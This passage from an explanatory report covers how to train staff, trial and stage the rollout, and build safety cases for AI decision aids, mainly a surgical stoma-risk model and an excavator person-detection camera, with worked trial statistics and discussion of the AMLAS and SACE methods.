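The evidence for explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. Explanations may still help with treatment decisions. One clinician in the Danish study wanted to see whether a patient's risk came from something the team could treat, such as anaemia, or had to accept, such as age. Support for showing the AI's uncertainty in this setting is mostly expert opinion.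 van de Sande and colleagues recommend it but did not test it. A hospital should test both explanations and uncertainty displays on cases with planted errors before assuming that they make decisions safer.

The main choice for alarms is the threshold. Suppose a camera detects 90% of people in the danger zone, and the operator acts in time on 90% of those alerts. Together they protect 81% of the people. A more sensitive setting detects 95%, but its extra false alarms reduce the operator's response to 80%, so only 76% are protected. In practice, responses may not fall this much. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which they made little difference. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. A contractor should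 therefore test two or three settings with its own operators and choose the one that protects the most people.

### A training programme

The trial in Pakistan suggests that general lessons about AI are not enough. No study described here tested a complete programme, but the one below is a reasonable design based on the errors observed in the experiments.

**Limits of the system.** Training begins with the system's intended use and examples of real failures. Surgeons learn that the stoma AI does not account for blood loss during the operation, and operators see footage of crouching workers the camera missed. QMIHSC (2014), a presentation at a Queensland mine safety conference, adds that an alarm that seems to be a nuisance may be real and result from the system's design. Operators who know why a radar reacts to a bank of earth are less likely to think the radar is broken.

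Trainees work through cases in which some of the AI's advice is wrong, without knowing which. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture and then did exercises using a chatbot. The planted errors must be ones a careful person could catch. A surgeon cannot know that a predicted 3% leak risk should have been 20%, but can notice that someone entered the wrong weight or that the patient has bled too much for the prediction to apply. Most of the advice should be correct, or trainees will learn to reject all of it.

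A simulator test needs enough cases with planted errors in the AI's advice to distinguish careful surgeons from lucky ones. Suppose the test includes 20 such cases, and a surgeon passes by following the wrong advice in no more than two. A surgeon who follows wrong advice 30% of the time would pass only about 4% of the time, while one who follows it 5% of the time would pass 92% of the time. With five cases and no errors allowed, the weaker surgeon would pass 17% of the time. The test also needs a minimum score for accepting correct advice, since a surgeon who rejected everything would otherwise pass.

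Assessors should test excavator operators in simulations where a person is near the machine and the camera gives no alert. It is fair to require operators to spot at least as many of these people as they did before they had the camera. The assessors should time responses near the end of a long session as well as at the start, because habituation takes time to develop.

**Supervised first uses.** An experienced colleague watches the first real cases or shifts and discusses each override with the surgeon or operator. Early results may be unrepresentative. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre to let doctors get used to the AI. Supervision should continue until the person meets the standard, which will take more uses for some people than for others.

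Surgeons and operators need a short reassessment at set intervals, and another whenever an update changes what the AI gets wrong. An operator who has learned that the camera system misses crouching workers may keep watching for that error after an update that fixes it but makes detection worse in rain.

**Practice without the AI.** Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. How often people need this is unknown. A surgeon who writes down an estimate before seeing the AI's prediction practises on every patient without adding risk. Switching off an excavator's camera on a busy site would endanger workers, so operators should practise in a simulator or an area closed to people on foot.

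### Surgeons and remote mine operators

Hospitals decide which procedures a surgeon may perform through credentialing, usually based on training, supervised cases and results. Credentialing can cover the use of an AI as an additional requirement for a procedure the surgeon already performs. Professional bodies have begun to define what this requirement should include, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely (cited by Pedersen and colleagues). A hospital should record which version of a system the surgeon trained on, because skill at catching one version's errors may not carry over to the next.

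Mine operators face a bigger change, because the AI can take over the job they were trained for. Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, reports that Australian mines are redefining roles and retraining workers as their fleets become autonomous. Gavin describes a fleet that people operate from hundreds of miles away. A former driver who becomes a remote supervisor no longer feels the truck slide or hears someone shout. They have to notice from a screen that one of many machines needs help, understand its state, and communicate with people near it. The earlier example of two trucks that drove off as operators boarded them shows what can happen when people misread that state.

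The retraining therefore needs different tests from a surgeon's. A supervisor should practise handling two machines that need help at once, losing the network, and clearing a truck to move while a colleague is on the ground. Overrides need particular attention because remote operators may be tempted to dismiss alerts when short of time. Mel Torrie, head of the automation company ASI, suggests in Gavin's article that overriding a safety feature should perhaps take more steps.

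A surgeon who uses the stoma AI still operates every week, but a remote supervisor may go months without driving and then have to recover a stranded truck by hand. A mine can either keep some supervisors in regular driving practice or assign recovery to a separate crew. Eventually, some supervisors will never have driven a haul truck, and they will need time in a simulator or cab to learn what the screen doesn't show.

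### The draft standard ISO 25366

Machinery makers have no finished international standard for testing an operator together with an automated control system. ISO is preparing one, ISO 25366, which would verify such systems using established techniques from human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment. The draft covers levels 1 to 5 of ISO 7334's automation classification for these machines and could also apply to other off-road machinery.

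ISO 25366 is meant for systems that makers develop and evaluate under the draft ISO 6135, so it will probably also exclude warning-only cameras, even though they depend most on the operator's response. The comment period on the working draft has closed, but the text has several stages to pass and may change considerably. Until it is finished, a buyer can ask any supplier how many working operators took part in its tests, how they responded when the system missed someone, and whether their reactions slowed over a full shift.

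## Introducing the system in stages, from silent running to randomised trials

A wrong decision in live use can hurt someone, so teams introduce a system in stages to limit how many people an early fault affects. The usual order is silent running, supervised first uses, a small prospective study, a randomised trial and wider release. Before each stage, the team writes down the condition for moving on and the events that would return the system to an earlier stage.

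### Silent running

Silent running means operating the system on live cases without showing its output to the people making the decisions. The stoma AI scores each patient before surgery and stores the prediction with a timestamp. The surgeon decides as usual, and a researcher later compares the prediction with the outcome.

Silent running can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. A stored record usually contains every blood result, but on the morning of an operation one may still be in the laboratory. It also shows how much the AI would change decisions. If surgeons make a stoma for 40 of 100 patients and the AI would recommend one for only 20, the team can study the charts of the patients on whom they disagree before anyone acts on the AI's recommendations.

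Silent running rarely lasts long enough to measure the miss rate. Showing that the stoma AI misses no more than 29% of leaks requires data on about 100 leaks. A hospital that does 100 of these operations a year, with a leak rate of 10%, would need ten years to collect that much data.

The surgeons' decisions also distort the comparison. Suppose the AI predicts a 15% risk of a leak for a group of patients, and the surgeons make stomas for all of them for other reasons. If a stoma prevents 64% of leaks, as in the randomised trial cited in *A risk prediction model for overall and Grade C anastomotic leakage*, only about 5% will have one. An accurate model would then seem to overstate the risk nearly threefold. The statistician has to allow for the stomas, which is difficult because surgeons do not assign them at random.

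A hospital might end the silent stage after 200 consecutive patients if predictions arrived in time for at least 95% of them, the team could explain every missing prediction, and the predicted risks were not clearly too high or too low. It should also decide beforehand what staff should do if they see a hidden output. They can reasonably keep quiet about a stoma prediction that nobody has yet shown to be useful, but anyone who sees live video of a worker lying behind an excavator should stop the machine.

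### Supervised first uses and small studies

Next, a few trained surgeons see the prediction, and a second surgeon has to agree before they leave out a stoma because of a low score. The team also needs a stopping rule, such as pausing if two of the first 20 patients without a stoma have a leak. If the true leak rate in this group were 2%, this rule would pause the work by chance about 6% of the time. It would do so about half the time at a true rate of 8%, and 82% of the time at 15%. This stage can therefore detect a large increase in harm but may well miss a moderate one.

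A small prospective study then follows every eligible patient at one or a few hospitals under a written protocol. It records how often surgeons follow the advice and whether the prediction fits into their working day, and it provides the event rates needed to plan a larger trial. Hospitals should move to the next stage only if surgeons use the system as intended and the results show no sign of serious harm.

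The European project CLASSICA is testing software that measures how a fluorescent dye spreads through a large rectal polyp during surgery and predicts whether the polyp contains cancer. CORDIS's *VALIDATING AI IN CLASSIFYING CANCER IN REAL-TIME SURGERY* describes three planned studies, in which surgeons first collect videos, then use the AI to guide biopsies, and finally use it to guide the removal of polyps. By April 2025, the project had analysed more than 150 procedures and recruited the first patients for the biopsy study, but was still preparing the removal study.

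Early results support this caution. *Artificial intelligence classification of rectal neoplasia by endoscopic fluorescence perfusion analysis* (Arezzo, 2026) reports on 182 patients, about 58% of whom had cancer. Two versions of the AI were right 61% and 63% of the time, barely better than calling every polyp cancer. Surgeons were right 79.5% of the time. Adding scans and the clinicians' own predictions raised the AI's accuracy to about 79%, about the same as the surgeons alone. The better combined version found more of the cancers than the surgeons did (86% compared with 79%) but raised more false alarms.

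*Protocol for CLASSICA software as medical device trial* (Niemiec and Arezzo, 2025) describes a plan to test the software on up to 127 patients at seven centres and compare its predictions with pathologists' findings. The trial can show how accurate the software is in live surgery, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on its sensitivity if 58% of the patients have cancer. It is not designed to show whether patients live longer or need fewer operations.

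A single case shows much less. An AI-assisted brain tumour operation in London in May 2026 could show that a team can use the software in a working theatre, but not how often the software causes harm. Even if such a system harmed one patient in ten, there would be a nine in ten chance of completing a single operation without harm.

### The Danish programme

The Danish tool AID-SURG has gone through most of these stages. Its developers built it from registry records of 18,403 patients who had bowel cancer surgery, then tested it on another 806, according to *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026). One hospital then used it to plan care for 194 patients. The model predicted each patient's risk of dying within a year and assigned the patient to one of four care packages, with more intensive care for those at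 higher risk.

Severe complications affected 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% of patients who received standard care, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. Medical complications, such as pneumonia, fell from 37.3% to 23.7%. If the 806 patients were also the comparison group, as the University of Copenhagen's total of 1,000 patients suggests, the plausible range for the fall in severe complications is about 3 to 15 percentage points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

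Other explanations are harder to exclude because the study compared two periods instead of randomising patients. Liu and colleagues note that general changes over time and differences between the patients may have contributed. The 194 patients also received both a prediction and a care package, and both were new. If physical training and treatment for anaemia help most people who get them, the hospital might have seen a similar fall by choosing packages by age.

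AIDPRO-CRC, a randomised trial at seven Danish hospitals, separates the two. Patients in both arms receive one of the same four packages, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*. In one arm the surgeon sees the AI's risk estimate before choosing the package, and in the other the surgeon chooses without it.

An earlier registration, MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, describes the procedure. The surgeon enters the same data for every patient, and the software then assigns the patient to an arm at random. In one arm it shows a predicted risk, and in the other it asks the surgeon to pick one of four risk bands (below 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 15%, or above 15%). Surgeons may overrule the AI but must record when they do. Patients do not know which arm they are in. Before the researchers learn which arm did better, the lead investigator must write two abstracts, each assuming a different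 arm did better.

This design isolates the model, but it makes any effect much smaller, because the arms can differ only for patients whom the surgeon would move to another group after seeing the AI's estimate. In the simulated meetings described earlier, the teams and the model disagreed in 19 of 96 decisions, or about 20%. Suppose the AI changed the package for 20% of patients and lowered their risk of severe complications by the pilot's full 8.9 points. The average risk across all patients would fall by only 1.8 points, from 28% to 26.2%, and a trial would need about 9,600 patients per arm to detect that difference.

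The trial is much smaller than that. The earlier registration listed 1,600 patients, with complications as the main outcome. The current one lists 1,200, a number chosen to detect a cost saving of about $95 per patient. The pilot's estimated saving, from the tool and the packages together, was about 18,000 Danish kroner, or well over $2,000. The researchers also expect that patients' outcomes will not get worse. But with 600 patients per arm and a complication rate near 25%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so a modest increase in complications could go unnoticed.

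Surgeons may also learn from the AI's estimates and apply what they learn to patients in the other arm, which would further reduce the difference. Recruitment began in October 2025, and Tundra Space's *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer* gives February 2028 as the completion date. Until then, the Danish evidence supports the combination of risk groups and care packages more strongly than it supports the AI.

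### The stoma trial

Shao and colleagues published a randomised trial of the stoma AI in *Nature Communications* in 2026, and EMJ reports the main results. The model came from earlier work at the same hospital. *Artificial intelligence assists surgeons' decision-making of temporary ileostomy* (2023) describes training and testing it on 2,240 patients. The trial's registration gives 2,369, so the trial may have used a later version. In the 2023 paper's two test groups, about 15% of flagged patients had a leak, compared with about 2% of the others, so flagged and unflagged patients fell on opposite sides of the 5% threshold used earlier.

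The researchers randomised 872 patients and analysed 750. In one arm surgeons decided about the stoma at their own discretion. In the other, the decision depended on the AI's predicted risk, according to MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence Assists Surgeons' Decision Making*. That is closer to following a rule than to taking advice, and surgeons who treat the score as one opinion among several may get different results. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

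| | AI-guided | Surgeon's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 382 | 368 |
| Had a stoma | 71 (18.6%) | 149 (40.5%) |
| Had a leak | 9 (2.4%) | 10 (2.7%) |
| Leak in a patient with a stoma | 5 | 1 |
| Leak in a patient without a stoma | 4 | 9 |

The AI arm had about 22 fewer stomas per 100 patients, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The trial does not show how much of the reduction required machine learning. Surgeons in the other arm made many stomas, and a simple score, or an instruction to make fewer, might also have reduced the number. A third arm using a simple score could have tested this.

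EMJ also reports that "unnecessary" stomas fell from 41.3% to 17.7%. These figures match the share of patients without a leak who had a stoma. By that definition, a stoma that prevented a leak counts as unnecessary, so the figures overstate how many stomas were unnecessary in both arms.

The last two rows of the table hint at a further benefit. In the AI arm, five of the nine patients with a leak already had a stoma, compared with one of ten in the other arm. In the Dutch hospitals described earlier, leaks were much less likely to require another abdominal operation when the patient had a stoma. But only 19 patients in the trial had leaks, and the difference between the arms could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

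The analysis left out 122 patients, or 14% of those randomised. If each arm began with 436, the analysis excluded 54 from the AI arm and 68 from the other. The registered exclusions include events during surgery, such as an interruption of more than 30 minutes or a Hartmann operation, in which the surgeon brings the bowel out as a colostomy instead of rejoining it.

Excluding patients who have no join, and so nothing to leak, can bias the comparison, because the surgeon may choose a Hartmann operation after learning what the AI recommends. A surgeon advised to leave out the stoma might not trust the join and might give the patient a colostomy instead. Excluding that patient would remove a high-risk patient from the AI arm and make its leak rate look better. Readers therefore need the reasons for exclusion in each arm and an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the arm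 to which they were randomised.

DataLookout's *Artificial Intelligence Assists Surgeons' Decision Making* shows that the sponsor also changed the trial's registration. The sponsor cut the target from 872 patients to 616 but still enrolled 872, and lengthened the eligibility criteria by about ten words in the update that marked the trial complete. Such changes can be harmless, but researchers should explain them, because changes made after seeing results can favour one arm.

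### How many patients a safety claim needs

Leak rates of 2.4% and 2.7% look the same, but they come from only 19 leaks. The difference is −0.36 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.0236 × 0.9764 / 382 + 0.0272 × 0.9728 / 368) ≈ 0.0115, or 1.15 points.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from about −2.6 to +1.9 percentage points. The AI could plausibly prevent up to 2.6 leaks per 100 patients or cause up to 1.9 more, which would raise the leak rate from 2.7% to 4.6%.

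To establish non-inferiority, a trial must show that the new method is not worse than the old by more than a margin set in advance. The AI passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. With a margin of two points, this result would just have passed, but a margin chosen after the results are known proves little. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to test non-inferiority formally. One more leak in the AI arm would have moved the upper end to about 2.2 points, and at these rates the 122 missing patients would have had about three leaks.

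To plan a trial that could settle the question, a statistician can use

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of patients per arm, p is the leak rate expected in both arms and d is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing if the two methods are equally safe. With a leak rate of 2.7%:

| Margin | Patients per arm | Per arm if 14% drop out |
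|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 1,030 | about 1,200 |
| 1 point | about 4,100 | about 4,800 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, so researchers have a strong incentive to choose a wide one. They should instead base it on the relative harms of a leak and a needless stoma. If a leak is 31 times as bad, as in the earlier example, about 0.7 extra leaks per 100 patients would cancel out the benefit of avoiding 22 stomas. A trial with a margin of 0.7 percentage points would need about 8,400 patients per arm. Patients who dread a stoma more would accept a wider margin.

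The trial also counted leaks for only 30 days. The Scandinavian figures given earlier suggest that as many again could appear within two years. Other hospitals may start from a much higher rate. In IntAct, a trial of the fluorescent dye that surgeons use to check blood supply, leaks followed 10% of operations with the dye and 15% without it, according to BJS Academy's *Intraoperative fluorescence angiography with indocyanine green to prevent anastomotic leak* (2026). Different patients and definitions may explain part of the difference between the two trials. A hospital with a 10% leak rate could not assume that patients the Wuhan model classed as low-risk would be low-risk there. At that rate, a trial would need about 3,500 patients per arm to show non-inferiority with a two-point margin.

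### From a closed test area to mixed traffic

Heavy machinery can go through similar stages, but the danger depends mainly on who can get near the machine. A contractor could open up access step by step:

| Stage | Arrangement | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test area | Dummies around a moving machine, volunteers only when it cannot move | Meets the miss rate and stopping distance set in the test plan |
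| Silent running | Normal work on site, with the alerts and automatic stop disconnected | Reviewers have checked the video for missed people, and the stops it would have made are few enough to work with |
| Supervised first uses | One machine with a working stop, behind barriers, with a spotter who can also stop it | No unexplained miss or restart over a set number of shifts |
| Small study, then a randomised comparison | Several machines and crews, still behind barriers | Fewer people in the danger zone during movement, and operators have not switched the system off |
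| Mixed traffic | Visiting drivers, other contractors and people on foot | Each new site passes its own silent run first |

During silent running, the operator works exactly as before, so existing protection stays in place. Even if the hidden results look good, the contractor should not remove a barrier or a spotter, because those results don't show how the operator will behave once the alarms sound.

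Deaths are far too rare to compare in a randomised trial, but the contractor can count how often someone is in the danger zone while the machine moves. The contractor switches the system on or off at random each week, and the camera keeps recording silently in the "off" weeks so that the counts are comparable. Suppose there are five such events per machine per week without the system, and the contractor wants to detect a 30% reduction. If events occur independently, 30 machine-weeks with the system and 30 without it would be enough, which six machines could provide in ten weeks. Events cluster by crew and by job, so the trial would need more machine-weeks than this.

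When a trial switches the camera on and off, operators who get used to it may check their mirrors less in the weeks without it, which would endanger people and make the system look better than it is. Randomising whole machines or crews avoids most of this problem but requires more of them.

Passing one stage is also weak evidence that a system will pass the next if the surroundings change. A machine that works well behind barriers has had little exposure to delivery drivers who do not know the site rules. The step to mixed traffic is larger still for a self-driving machine, because other drivers have to predict what it will do. The water cart's driver failed to do this in the collision described earlier.

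### Wider release

A hospital that adopts the stoma AI after a successful trial should still run it silently for a few weeks, because its laboratory or record system may differ from those in the trial. A hospital group can also introduce the system at one hospital after another in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. A fall in leaks soon after each hospital starts using the AI is more likely to be due to the AI than a fall everywhere in the same month, which probably has another cause, such as a new surgical stapler. Each hospital eventually gets the system, which can make this design easier to accept than a trial in which half never do. Surveillance then continues for as long as the system is in use.

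### When a trial is unnecessary or too slow

Some changes do not need a randomised trial. After ordinary software testing, a hospital can add a check that rejects a patient weight of 700 kg. Staged introduction may be enough for a camera that only prevents a stationary excavator from moving while someone stands behind it, because engineers can measure the stop directly and a false stop delays work by a few seconds. This holds provided the contractor checks that operators still look behind the machine themselves.

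Critics are also right that trials take a long time. Shao and colleagues began recruiting in September 2021, finished collecting their main results in March 2025 and published in 2026. If the AI is as safe as surgeons' judgement, a hospital doing 200 of these operations a year would have made about 44 avoidable stomas in each year of waiting. Developers may also have replaced a model by the time its trial ends.

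But a plausible benefit can fail to appear, or remain uncertain, even after a large trial. IntAct included 766 operations, yet its five-point difference in leaks could still have been due to chance (p = 0.087). Without a trial, hospitals might have adopted the dye everywhere and never learned whether it worked. The stakes are higher for the stoma AI, because it leads surgeons to leave out a protection patients would otherwise have.

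Much of the evidence from a trial can also apply to a newer model if it selects nearly the same patients, because the decision to leave out a stoma at a given risk is what helps or harms the patient. The team can run both versions on stored cases and concentrate on the patients for whom the results differ.

Researchers can go further and test the decision itself. Epistemonikos' *REsults of LOw Anterior Resections With or Without Preventive Stoma* (2026) describes a trial that randomises patients with a low predicted risk to have a stoma or not, and tests whether the rate of leaks within 30 days is non-inferior without one. Every patient in such a trial helps answer the question, whereas many patients in a trial comparing AI with surgeons would get the same treatment in either arm.

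Trials can also be faster. In AIDPRO-CRC, the software that displays the prediction also randomises the patient, so enrolment takes little extra work once the patient has agreed. A stoma trial with a two-point margin needs about 2,400 patients, allowing for dropouts. If every patient agreed, enrolment would take 24 years at one hospital doing 100 operations a year, or one year across 24 such hospitals.

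## Writing the safety case

After the trials, a team has hazard analyses, test reports and training records, but nobody has yet argued from them that the system is safe enough to use. A safety case makes that argument. It links the evidence to a claim about a stated use, in enough detail for someone else to check the reasoning. A small piece of one, for the excavator camera, has five parts:

| Part | Example |
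|---|---|
| Claim | The camera misses fewer than 1% of standing adults in dry daylight |
| Context | This software version, on this excavator, with the camera at a stated height |
| Evidence | 300 trials without a miss |
| Argument | With a miss rate of 1% or more, such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time |
| Assumptions | The trials were independent, and workers look enough like the volunteers |

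A full case has many such claims beneath one top claim. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims branching downwards until each branch ends in evidence.

A checklist can show that someone ran a test, but not why the result is good enough for a particular use. A certificate records an assessor's decision that a product met certain requirements. It can serve as evidence in a safety case, but a certified stop circuit does not help a worker whom the camera fails to detect. A safety case sets out the reasoning, so a contractor can notice that every trial took place in daylight and refuse to rely on the system at night.

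### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of the safety case that covers a machine learning model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Teams follow the stages during development and return to an earlier one when a later one reveals a problem. Each stage includes a template for its part of the argument.

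| Stage | What the team produces | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the model's role, and the safety requirements the model must meet | Which hazard does each requirement address, and who else could catch the error? |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for the model, and a check that they match the requirements from scoping | Could a model meet every target and still be dangerous? |
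| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate sets of data (for development, internal testing and verification), and a log of how the team made them | What is missing, and why is that acceptable? |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design choices, and internal test results | Why this model, and not another that also passed? |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never used, and a justification of that data | Who kept the data from the developers, and does it include the hardest realistic cases? |
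| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the equipment and surroundings, and tests of the installed system | What differs from the tested system, and who would notice if an assumption stopped being true? |

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the stages for a self-driving car that must detect stop signs. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then account for how many signs the car passes, how many video frames show each one, and the car's braking distance. From these they derive three requirements: the model must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

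For the second stage, the team combines the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A single number is convenient for developers, but mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, so a model could reach 0.90 while missing too many signs. The team therefore still has to show that the model meets all three requirements, and an assessor should ask for each result separately.

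Someone also has to convert results per image into results per person. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a sign detector for aircraft that confirms a sign only if it detects it in a required number of 12 consecutive images. Suppose an excavator camera worked this way, required detections in at least six of the 12 images, and detected a person in 75% of images. It would miss about 1.4% of people if its errors in different images were independent, and more if something hid the person in all 12. At 30 images a second, 12 images take 0.4 seconds, longer than the 0.3 seconds that ISO 16001 allows for detection.

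Under AMLAS, data should be relevant to the real use, accurately labelled and balanced between categories, and it should cover the full range of conditions. In the stop sign example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not use. The conditions include four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but an assessor should still expect gaps in the data and ask how the team decided which gaps to accept.

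If several models meet every requirement, the team has to choose, for example, between one with fewer misses and one with fewer false detections. During verification, testers add deliberately difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light, and they can thicken the fog until the model fails.

The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on that computer. The same would apply to a small computer in an excavator's cab. Using a system can also reveal hazards that nobody predicted. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the cancerous tissue. The hazard analysis had not included this error, so the team had to revise the analysis.

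*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a system that detects pedestrians and brakes a car. The case contains 34 pieces of evidence and related documents, even though the researchers deliberately kept the operating conditions narrow. They found simulated images especially limited as examples of things that are not pedestrians. The whole team also had to agree on the formula for selecting a model, because it determined how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss. The system runs only in a simulator, so an excavator maker could reuse the structure of the argument but not the evidence.

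### Covering the whole system with SACE

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis behind them overlooked children, a team could complete all six stages and still have a detector that misses children. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), also from York, covers the rest of the system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* explains that the AMLAS case fits inside the SACE case.

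Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out eight stages:

1. define the operating context;
2. identify hazardous scenarios;
3. decide how the system must behave to control them;
4. turn that behaviour into safety requirements;
5. design the system to meet the requirements;
6. manage failures that the design itself could introduce;
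7. plan for operation outside the defined context;
8. verify the system.

The seventh stage covers what happens when the excavator is outside its tested conditions, which a test report can easily leave out. If fog arrives during a shift, for example, the machine still has people around it. The maker has to show that the system would recognise the change and that someone could bring the machine to a safe state.

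The guidance also explains how much detail to include when describing the context. "People" is too broad if children behave differently from adults, and "doors" is too broad if a laser scanner cannot detect translucent ones. But each added detail multiplies the number of combinations to analyse.

SACE does not cover some of the hardest decisions, such as what counts as "sufficiently safe", which someone must define beforehand. It covers only work done before the system enters use, and considers one autonomous system at a time. Because it is meant for systems that can make decisions free from direct human control, it suits an automatic stop better than a warning display or the stoma AI, both of which need a person to act on their output.

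### Safety cases in hospitals

In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues asked two makers of medical AI how AMLAS compared with their own practice. One maker's software reads mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Each maker took part in three one-hour workshops.

Both makers thought they could follow the method, and they already did much of the work it requires. But neither explicitly derived the model's targets from hazards in the wider system, and they mostly treated good performance figures as evidence of safety. One aimed for an AUC above 0.80, which does not show what happens to a patient the model ranks too low. That maker also thought extra data to set aside for verification might be hard to find.

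The researchers found gaps in AMLAS too. It gave too little detail on monitoring after installation, did not explicitly include the hospital in deployment, and could have been clearer about where clinicians should take part. They concluded that the method suits healthcare but needs extra guidance.

That conclusion rests on two companies. The authors included one of AMLAS's developers and employees of two health technology companies, and the programme behind AMLAS funded the work. The review is reasonable evidence that makers can use the method, but it did not test whether the method makes their products safer.

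England's National Health Service (NHS) has since published a supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. It identifies where clinicians should contribute, such as describing how patients move through care, checking the data, and testing the installed system. It also adds requirements on bias and on data drift, a change in the distribution of the data once the model is in use. Makers should not assume that a hospital's own past records are free of bias, because changes in equipment, staff and procedures all affect them. For the stoma AI, the records would also reflect surgeons' old habits in deciding who gets a stoma.

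The NHS also has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. DCB0129 requires a maker to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. On its page *Clinical Safety*, NHS England lists the documents it accepts as evidence: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 requires the hospital to manage the risks of introducing a new or modified system.

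The second standard matters because the maker cannot know everything about a hospital. The maker of the stoma AI might show that its predictions are accurate when all the blood results are available. Only the hospital can show that its laboratory usually delivers them before surgery, and that the team knows what to do when it doesn't.

The current versions date from 2018. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards, and all of them identified gaps, including in the governance of AI. They also thought compliance checks were too weak. A public consultation on revising both standards ran from June to September 2026. Until revised versions appear, a hospital can use AMLAS and the supplement to cover what the standards leave out about machine learning.

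### A safety case for the excavator camera

For example, a safety case might cover a camera that triggers an automatic stop on an excavator digging a trench on a fenced site. Its top claim, using an invented figure, could be "There is less than one occasion per 1,000 shifts when someone enters the moving excavator's danger zone and the stop does not protect them."

The context is one excavator model with one software version and a stated camera position, digging in daylight without lifting. The contractor and workers' representatives have agreed on the limit. The assumptions are that only adults are on the site and that crews work much as they did during the tests.

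| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers the ways this machine could strike someone | FMEA and STPA, reviewed by operators and an independent engineer |
| People enter the danger zone no more than once in ten shifts | Video of 30 shifts without an entry, checked by people |
| The camera misses fewer than 1% of people in each of 20 combinations of posture and weather | 300 independent trials without a miss for each combination |
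| The machine stops before it reaches a person the camera has detected | Stopping tests at full swing speed, tests with deliberate faults, and the performance level calculation |
| The stop stays switched on and in its tested condition | Logs of muting, daily lens checks and a record of software versions |

Multiplying the rates in the second and third sub-claims gives the rate of unprotected entries. With at most 0.1 entries per shift and a miss rate below 1%, there are fewer than 0.001 unprotected entries per shift, or one per 1,000 shifts. The other sub-claims make this calculation valid. The calculation does not rely on the operator seeing anyone, so an alert operator adds a margin of safety.

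Now suppose an assessor finds that the team finished only 19 of the 20 combinations. The team's 5,700 trials without a miss are enough to support an overall miss rate below about 0.05%, but none included a worker crouching in heavy rain, as pipe layers on this site do. If a quarter of entries involved a worker crouching in heavy rain, and the camera missed 40% of those, this cause alone would produce one unprotected entry per 100 shifts, ten times the limit.

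This gap defeats the top claim, and more dry-weather trials would not close it. The team can run the 300 missing trials, or narrow the claim by excluding heavy rain and requiring the machine to stop work when heavy rain starts. If the team narrows the claim, the contractor also has to show that crews obey the new rule.

### What changes for the stoma AI

The hazard analysis and the version records remain, but much of the rest changes:

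- The top claim is about patients' outcomes. For example, surgeons who use the prediction make fewer stomas without raising the leak rate by more than an agreed margin.
- The context includes the eligibility rules, the hospital's definition of a leak, and the limit on blood loss.
- Nothing corresponds to the barrier, because the tool is meant to influence the decision for every eligible patient.
- External validation replaces the staged encounters. It has to cover calibration as well as the miss rate, because patients have different thresholds.
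- The surgeon's decision replaces the stop circuit. The evidence comes from simulations with planted errors and from supervised first uses.
- A further sub-claim covers what happens to patients when surgeons follow the advice, and it needs a randomised trial.

The trial by Shao and colleagues does not fully support that last sub-claim. Its results are compatible with 1.9 extra leaks per 100 patients, while the margin in the earlier example was only about 0.7. Under that margin, a hospital could not yet support the top claim for routine use, but it could make a narrower case for using the tool in a closely monitored study.

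### Criticisms of safety cases

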